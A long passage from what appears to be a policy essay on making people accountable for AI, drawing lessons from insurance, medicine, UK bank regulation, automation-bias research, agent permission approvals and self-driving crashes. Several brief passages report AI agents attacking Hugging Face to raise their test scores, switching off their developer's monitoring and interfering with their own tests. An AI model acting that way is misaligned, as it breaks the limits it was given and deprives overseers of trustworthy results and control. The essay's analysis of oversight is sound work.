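If people use an AI system a million times a day after testing, it could still make as many as 3,000 dangerous mistakes daily. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and people keep finding new uses. AI systems can also interfere with their own tests, which a boiler cannot do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get data that would raise their test scores.

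Copying an AI model makes inspection easier, because one test can cover every copy, but it also puts any flaw in every copy, as happened with the 737 MAX. This is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat Hartford's success. If each of 2,500 boilers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year, an insurer can expect two or three claims and will almost never face more than ten. If 2,500 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a flaw in it harms them all, the average number of claims is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and face 2,500 claims at once in a rare bad one.

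A shared pool like the nuclear industry's could spread that loss among AI developers and give them a reason to inspect one another. It would probably be harder to run than the nuclear pool. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how their plants worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. Regulators also knew where every reactor was, while anyone can run a downloaded model in private.

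AI systems also change more often than boilers, which needed a test only once a year. A developer can update a model at any time, and a deployer can give it new tools or instructions. MCAS shows how an approval can become worthless when the system changes without the regulator's knowledge. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, so regulators would need to decide in advance which changes require a new test.

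Two lessons apply even without a test of soundness. Inspectors should not need the favour of the company they inspect, whether it pays their fees or their salaries. Investigators need a record, and someone has to arrange to keep it before an accident happens. For an AI agent, that record would have to be stored where the agent cannot alter it, since OpenAI has reported agents that were able to switch off the company's monitoring.

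## What medicine and banking show

Boiler inspectors and aircraft regulators mainly approved machines. Oversight in medicine and banking focuses more on who may hold a position and what that person must answer for. This approach could suit AI, because a regulator without a reliable test for a model can still ask whether the person in charge of it did her job.

### How American doctors answer for their work

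Suppose an American surgeon damages a nerve during a routine operation. The state medical board that licensed her can suspend or revoke her licence. But a licence usually covers operations she has never performed, so the hospital makes a narrower check called credentialing. The hospital confirms her training and record, decides which procedures she may perform there, and can withdraw that permission while her licence stays in force.

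The patient can also sue for malpractice. He has to prove that his doctor's care fell below the standard of a competent doctor and that this caused his injury. The doctor's insurer normally pays the damages.

A national database connects the three. Insurers report malpractice payments to it, and hospitals report serious restrictions on a doctor's work. A hospital has to consult it before letting a new doctor treat patients, so the surgeon cannot escape a bad record by moving to another state. But if the patient never sues and the surgeon's colleagues say nothing, the database will have no record of the injury.

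### Eight claims from 280 negligent injuries

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how often injured patients sue. Its researchers reviewed the records of patients treated in New York State hospitals in 1984. *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients* reports that medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, and that negligence caused 27.6% of those injuries:

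0.037 × 0.276 = about 1% of stays

Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched a random sample of 31,429 patients with the state's malpractice claims. They identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim, or about 1 in 65, with a confidence interval of 0 to 3.2%.

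The statewide totals look better. There were an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, which might suggest that 13% of the victims sued. But most claims in the sample came from patients who, according to the reviewers, had not suffered a negligent injury. Applying the 1.53% rate to the whole state gives:

27,179 × 0.0153 = about 416 claims from negligently injured patients

3,570 − 416 = 3,154 other claims

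About 88% of claims would then have come from other patients. Even at the top of the margin of error, the figure would be about three-quarters.

The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* points out that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims in the sample. The company insures doctors against malpractice suits, so it has an interest in making claims look weak. The reviewers also had only the written records, and doctors often disagree about whether a record shows negligence. Some of the 26 patients may have had good claims that were not evident from their records.

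The study is still strong evidence against relying on liability alone. Suppose a hospital could spend $10,000 to prevent a negligent injury that would cost a patient $100,000. If 1.53% of such patients sued, and all of them won, the hospital could expect to save only:

$100,000 × 0.0153 = $1,530

A hospital that considered only its legal costs would not spend the money. But doctors also care about their patients and reputations, and many fear lawsuits more than the odds justify.

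The figures are four decades old and come from one state, so they do not predict how often people will sue over AI. But someone harmed by an AI system often has less information than a hospital patient, who at least knows who treated her. A rejected job applicant may not even know that software read his application. Licensing and credentialing have an advantage over lawsuits because they can stop an unsafe doctor before any patient has sued.

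### Clinical AI and unassigned duties

Hospitals decide which surgeons may perform which operations, but they have not always controlled the use of software as carefully. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear or neglected responsibility for choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Such a vacuum can exist even where the law applies. For example, a patient might have a good negligence claim against a hospital where nobody had the job of checking whether the software worked.

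This distinction narrows the dispute between people who rely on existing law and people who want to design accountability. Existing law can identify the hospital as the defendant after an injury, but the hospital still has to decide which of its staff should prevent similar injuries.

One of Agyei's cases is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold it to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported testing it on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Epic could say that each hospital should test the model on its own patients, a hospital that it had trusted Epic's figures, and a doctor that she had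 received no alert. The Michigan researchers found the problem using records their hospital already had, so a hospital could have made someone responsible for running such a test before switching the model on.

In Agyei's other cases, different duties were missing. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was trained partly on invented patients, and the news site STAT reported in 2018 that some of its recommendations were unsafe. Someone needed to compare its advice with the results of real treatment. In Thailand, nurses using Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease often had to photograph patients in poorly lit rooms. The system rejected about a fifth of the images, and clinics had to refer those patients elsewhere. Rejecting unreadable images was correct, but someone should have checked the rooms first. Agyei also discusses the American algorithm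 that underestimated Black patients' needs, where the missing duty was to compare results across many patients.

Agyei proposes assigning duties for each stage of a system's life, including investigating incidents and telling patients how to seek redress. The law does not yet require all of these duties. Assigning a duty to a doctor would also not guarantee that she notices the software's mistakes, as experiments with radiologists have found.

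### Naming who answers in a British bank

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators struggled to penalise senior bankers, who could say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. In 2016 the UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to make these excuses harder to use. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

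Under the regime, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. It must also submit a statement of responsibilities describing the parts of the business that person will answer for. If the firm's payment system fails, the regulator can look up who was responsible for it.

A senior manager must take reasonable steps to make sure her part of the business follows the rules, meaning the steps a competent person in her position would have taken. She does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken such steps, much as the American steamboat act of 1838 made owners disprove negligence. Parliament dropped this plan before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that a manager failed to take them.

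Firms must check each year that employees below senior manager level who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to most other staff.

### The fine for TSB's failed migration

The closest precedent for holding someone personally responsible for a complex system is the case of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB. TSB had about 5.2 million customers and still ran on computers belonging to Lloyds, its former owner. In 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB and planned to move it to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build and run with many subcontractors.

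According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the move and of TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB had moved a few services early, and each of these moves had problems, but he did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS was capable of doing the work. He did help to postpone the main move from November 2017, when the programme was running late.

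On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it felt comfortable the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It had confirmations from three of its four critical subcontractors. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests, and Abarca did not ask for updated ones. On 17 April he assured the board, in a single paragraph, that it could rely on what SABIS had told him, but the board's papers never included SABIS's letter.

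TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

The PRA based Abarca's fine on his income from TSB in the previous tax year, which was £777,357. It set the rate at 15% because the failure was serious, although it found no dishonesty or recklessness. He then received a 30% discount for settling:

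£777,357 × 0.15 = about £116,600

£116,600 × 0.70 = £81,620

That was about five and a half weeks' income, and it came five years after the failure. The two regulators had already jointly fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* reports that TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

The platform failed because of mistakes in its configuration, capacity and code. The PRA only had to show that Abarca had relied on a supplier's promise without checking it, not that he had made those mistakes or could have predicted them. Matthias's argument that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for it matters less here, because Abarca controlled what he asked SABIS and what he told the board. The regulator also had more success against Abarca than prosecutors had against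 Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, partly because the prosecutors had to prove fraud.

Suppose a bank's head of lending wants to use an AI model, and its developer writes that it expects the remaining fairness tests to go well. After the TSB case, she should ask for the results, find out which tests are unfinished and check again if a trial goes badly. She can do this without understanding the model's weights. But even the developer may not know how the model will handle unusual applicants. If she takes every reasonable step and the model still discriminates, the regulator should not fine her, although the bank may owe the applicants compensation.

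The precedent also applies only within the regulated industry. Abarca answered to the PRA because he worked for a bank, but the engineers and managers at SABIS did not answer to it. Those at an AI company that supplies a bank generally would not either.

### Whether the regime changed how bankers behave

Public fines against senior managers have been rare. The first came in 2018, when the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Many investigations end without a penalty, so that number is a better measure of the regulator's activity than of how many managers failed.

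A small number of fines could mean that the regime works, and that managers may behave better because they expect to answer for their decisions. It could also mean that it is hard to prove a manager failed to take reasonable steps. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, the great majority of firms it surveyed thought behaviour had improved. However, they were answering their own regulator, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime to compare them with.

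In July 2025 the government began consulting on a simpler version of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade associations. Several respondents said that the yearly certificates for less senior staff had become a formality. A minority thought the certificates encouraged people below the top to take responsibility. Several firms said that the threat of personal accountability put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This suggests that senior people take the regime seriously, but it is also a drawback.

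The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden. Most of the regulators' first changes took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The government also plans to remove the certification rules from statute, let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval, and leave the details of statements of responsibilities to the regulators. The Treasury says ten years of experience show that several of the statutory requirements do not improve conduct further. This claim is about paperwork, and the government wants to keep individual accountability. But if firms update their statements of responsibilities less often, it could become harder to tell who was in charge of an AI system that had moved between departments.

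### Who answers for a bank's AI

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, asked the FCA in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do to prevent harm from AI. The committee worried that the regulators were waiting for something to go wrong. In their replies, summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the regulators pointed to their existing rules, including the senior managers regime.

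The FCA had meanwhile asked one of its executives, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), nobody who responded to his review wanted to change how the regime assigns accountability. Mills agreed that the regime still works for less autonomous uses of AI, but told the FCA to clarify how it applies once several systems share a decision. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) raises the problem of what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop.

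National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the FCA's examples, published on 19 October, contain no new rules. Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their area, and get expert help where they need it. Some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability. These firms already had senior managers with written responsibilities, so the gaps support the view that accountability has to be designed.

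According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA published 20 short case studies, which it calls illustrative. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complains that they give little indication of what the regulator expects. A manager who wants to know how many tests are enough will have to wait until the FCA issues more guidance or fines someone else. The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents that make payments and investments, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It will cover how to identify an agent, what authority a customer has given it and who is accountable for what it does.

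### When chief executives certify the accounts

The United States tried a simpler way to make executives answer for complex organisations. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign its financial reports. They must certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

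Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to face trial under the act. HealthSouth, the hospital company he ran, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A civil court, which did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

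Studies of the wider effect have reached different results. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of nearly 1,000 large companies to certify their accounts. The economists Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices did not react, which suggests that investors learned nothing from the signatures. But Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that banks' share prices rose. Outsiders find it particularly hard to judge what a bank owns, so investors may learn more from a signature at a bank.

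The accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but more often changed the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research. The act also created a new regulator for auditors and required more work on internal controls, so nobody can attribute these changes to the signatures alone.

A certificate limited to what an executive knows would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from the victim, so until then its chief executive could truthfully have certified that he knew of no such incident. A certificate that he had evaluated the company's monitoring would have been more useful, because he would have had to ask whether anyone could tell what the agents were doing. Abarca's assurance to TSB's board, also a kind of certificate, did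 not prevent the failure, but it gave the PRA a clear record of what he had claimed and what he had not checked.

### Whether AI developers could be a profession

Some people want to license the individuals who build AI as states license doctors. The best argument is that an engineer who ignored a dangerous test result could lose the right to work for any developer, whereas an engineer who is only dismissed can join a competitor the next week. A licence could also help her resist pressure from her employer. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve each release, a company could not replace someone who refused with an unlicensed colleague.

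American law only partly protects AI engineers who report dangers or refuse unsafe work. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. State law also protects workers who refuse to break the law. But an engineer who refuses to release a model she considers unsafe may have no protection if the model is legal. Doctors can also face retaliation from their employers, but a hospital manager who orders a dangerous operation usually knows that it puts the surgeon's licence at risk.

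Licensing also needs an agreed body of knowledge, and AI developers have only part of one. They share methods for training and testing models but don't agree on what would show that a powerful model is safe. Many of the people Nguyen and colleagues interviewed had never come across the ethical standards for their own work. An examiner could ask candidates how to measure bias or protect a log from tampering, but not how to verify a model's goals, because there is no accepted method for doing so.

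Software engineers have already debated this. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computing professionals, opposed licensing them because it thought knowledge in the field was too immature for a licence to guarantee safe software. Texas licensed some anyway. A national licensing exam began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Turnout was low mostly because few employers required the licence, so it does not show that a compulsory one would fail.

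States licensed doctors long before medicine could cure most diseases, so immature knowledge does not rule out licensing in AI. But licensing too early could reassure the public without making AI safer, and it could keep out capable newcomers. It might also punish the wrong people, because engineers rarely decide whether to run a test without safety filters, and the executives who do may never have trained a model.

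Licensing the company would avoid some of these problems. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate an agency that could license developers of the most capable models and withdraw the licence if they broke safety rules. Such an agency would need outside audits or its own inspectors. It might also be more reluctant to close a company with hundreds of millions of users than to suspend one engineer, which would affect almost nobody else.

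The British banking regime suggests a third option that does not require AI development to become a profession. Bank technology chiefs need not belong to a licensed profession, yet the PRA could decide what a reasonable one would have done at TSB. A similar law for AI developers could require each company to name the person responsible for testing, the person responsible for monitoring and the person who can stop a model. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a regulator could ask the head of monitoring why nobody noticed it for days. It could fairly fine her only if she had the staff, authority and time to act.

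## Whether a named person can answer for a system faster than they are

Under Britain's banking rules, a named manager answers for a whole area of a bank. Most schemes for AI name someone who works much more directly with the system. For example, a clerk confirms the software's refusals, a radiologist checks its reading of a scan, or a programmer approves each command that an agent wants to run. Human oversight of this kind means that an organisation assigns someone to review, correct or stop a system. It costs little to set up and appears to settle who is accountable, but holding that person to account is fair only if she could have prevented the harm.

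### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine a case before the system acts, and information that does not come only from the system she is checking. She also needs the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse the output or stop the system. If any of these is missing, her approval means very little. A pension clerk who sees only the word "refused" cannot check the decision, however much time she has. If her manager counts every override against her, she has formal authority but cannot use it freely.

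*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out similar conditions. The overseer must have causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control and intentions matter because a reviewer with the necessary power and information can still be too tired to use them, or care only about clearing the queue. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poor arrangements give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

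### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Psychologists have studied this problem in aviation since the 1990s. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

The aid stayed silent on six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Psychologists call this tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking "automation bias". The aid was still useful, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others. They also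 didn't trust it completely, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors by telling some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites this result but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with machines.

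Airline pilots responded differently in a flight simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias*. Telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots already expect to answer for every flight, so a researcher's reminder may have added little.

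A named person may do better if she expects someone to question her. But the effect could disappear in a job where nobody ever does, and the software may weaken it too. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that decision aids can erode accountability by reducing users' sense of responsibility, particularly in military work.

### How experts respond to wrong suggestions

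Competence only partly protects people from a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

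The experiment shows that a specialist can abandon a judgement she would probably have got right alone. Its results can't be used to estimate how many cancers radiologists miss in practice, because the researchers made up the suggestions and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong so often.

A smaller study gives a more encouraging result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience is enough, but it suggests the answer depends on the task.

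How the software presents its information also affects how well a person can check it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, so a person's judgement was most needed. Seeing the model's leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly improve it on the 76 questions the model got wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people checking facts relied too heavily on a model when they saw its full output. When they saw only the evidence it had found, its mistakes did not make them less accurate. An organisation that wants an independent check should therefore show the reviewer the evidence before the model's verdict.

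### Approving what an agent does

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them, since most of the commands are probably safe.

The company therefore ran a better test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

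Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of them. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had checked every command, they would together have stopped:

(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands, so the human added almost nothing. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier for most users, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

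Ordinary users did better in an experiment with fewer actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or announcing a trip in public. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Another group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked 39.6% of the unrequested actions (97 of 245).

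That second group saw fewer requests, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants may have felt that their rules already protected them. A few may also have welcomed the unrequested help, since one of the seven actions was a harmless call to confirm a flight. People in every group reported having a lot of control, although many had approved actions nobody had asked for.

Programmers can misjudge how well they are checking code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people working with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In one kind of task, the faulty code passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

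Beginners fixed 16.7% of these hidden faults and advanced programmers 57.1%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Time did. People who fixed a fault spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. At the slower pace, a programmer working for eight hours could check:

480 / 10.8 = about 44 functions

An agent can easily write more than that in a day. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people.

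Programmers do not necessarily want to approve everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Some users work out a better division of labour themselves. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. These users can answer for whether they monitored the agent, even if not for each command.

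### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The batch rejections at Cigna show how the reviewer's job can shrink to almost nothing while her name stays on the decision. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months. Software had first flagged claims in which the treatment did not match Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors' total working time would have been:

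300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 78 doctors for those two months. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures. It also said that it reviewed the claims after patients had received treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill.

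The doctors had the training to judge a claim and, at least formally, the authority to approve it, but they did not have time to open the file. If a patient asked one of them why she had rejected his claim, she could only repeat the software's reason. The executives who approved the batches could give a better account, because they decided how much time a claim deserved. This is the low accountability elasticity that Stanford Law School describes, in which decisions multiply while the capacity to examine them barely grows.

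### Where human review works

Overworked people also make poor decisions without any software. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the debtor has usually not responded. Its staff have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 92 such requests in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, but the court had granted those six anyway.

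Worledge and colleagues then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked each to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some also saw an AI system's recommendations, with quotations from the case files that they could check. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and about 26% faster. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor's request for judgment did not match its original complaint, a defect that should have reduced the award. Students with the AI caught 94% of these mismatches, and those without it caught 61%. Students with the AI followed some of its wrong recommendations but corrected most of them.

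This is good evidence that human oversight can work under favourable conditions. The students had few cases, could compare each recommendation with the original document, and lost nothing by rejecting it. The experiment does not show that the court's staff would do as well in four minutes.

Anthropic's data also support the defenders of oversight. Users approve 97% of the agent's single requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. Plans come less often, concern something the user cares about, and are easy to change at that stage. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, though it doesn't prove that she found a real mistake. The matplotlib volunteer who refused an AI agent's code was in a similar position, since he had one request to consider and a clear right to refuse it.

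### What the policies require

Lawmakers have often required human oversight without asking whether these conditions hold. In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies made flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person has the final say, and then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

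Before agencies use an algorithm, Green wants them to show that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review their case. This rightly puts the burden on the organisation that chooses the system. But the Los Angeles audit suggests that agencies should have to test their existing human procedures in the same way. Otherwise they might reject a poor algorithm and keep a human procedure that is worse.

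Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act partly meets Green's demand. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these rules cover most of what a reviewer needs, but neither sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to argue that 1.2 seconds is too short for effective oversight.

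Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to verify each match separately. Skitka found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone, but those crews worked together. Two people who check without seeing each other's answers might do better.

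These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call the delay part of a "regulatory retreat" and argue that agents already act faster than people can intercept them. The extra time would be useful if regulators spent it testing which kinds of oversight work.

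### The safety driver in Tempe

When oversight fails, blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.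 Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019, a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled privately with members of Herzberg's family and sold its self-driving business in 2020.

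Vasquez had the authority and skill to brake, and might have had enough time if she had been watching. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had done too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when automation works well. Managers could have reviewed recordings of their drivers but rarely did. Uber had designed a job that required hours of constant attention from someone with almost nothing to do, and had then removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was looking at her phone.

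In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the person in the car. The jury in the later Tesla case divided the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, which fits the facts in Tempe better. According to Medsker and Virmani, junior operators and other workers who correct AI systems behind the scenes also risk taking the blame alone, because companies can present a system as autonomous while leaving those workers exposed to liability.

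### Moving responsibility to the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by letting the government authorise a car to drive itself only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. She still has to make sure the car is insured and children wear seat belts.

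She must also be ready to take over when the car signals her to. If she ignores the signal, she becomes responsible for the driving again after a set period. The Act therefore ties her responsibility to a clear warning and enough time to respond, whereas Vasquez had to notice for herself that the software was failing.

The Act also allows for a named person, but in a more suitable job. An authorised company can be required to nominate someone to answer for the safety information it gives the government. If the company lies or hides something important, that person can be prosecuted too. Like a senior manager in a British bank, the nominee can ask staff for evidence before signing anything, and does not have to react within seconds.

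Most of this is not yet in force, and the government plans to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses so that pilot services could begin in 2026. Until the government authorises a car under the Act, the human driver keeps the usual responsibilities.

The driver's immunity covers only authorised cars, which leaves a gap in the kind of situation in which Herzberg was killed. A safety driver testing an unauthorised car in Britain could still be prosecuted for what the software does while she is supposed to be watching it, and the company's new responsibilities would not apply to that car.

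AI developers' tests raise the same difficulty at greater speed. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from an attack that lasted about two and a half days, or about one every 13 seconds. Nobody at OpenAI could have sensibly approved each one. But Gaube and colleagues distinguish such real-time checking from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over a longer period and change how the system works. Someone at OpenAI decided which safety filters to remove and how closely to monitor the agents. These decisions did not have to be made at the agents' speed, and before a test begins, a company can name the person who will make them.

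## Whether duties should grow with capability, with use or with the developer

Most organisations that use AI don't need to name someone in charge of dangerous tests, so a law that requires this has to specify whom it covers. Extra duties could begin when a model becomes capable enough, when someone uses an AI system for a sensitive purpose, or when a developer becomes large enough. People who agree that accountability has to be designed still disagree about which of these conditions the law should use, and the choice determines who can avoid the duties.

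### Training computation as a proxy

Duties based on capability can apply before a dangerous model hurts anyone. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category covers the most advanced models at the time and any others with an equivalent impact.

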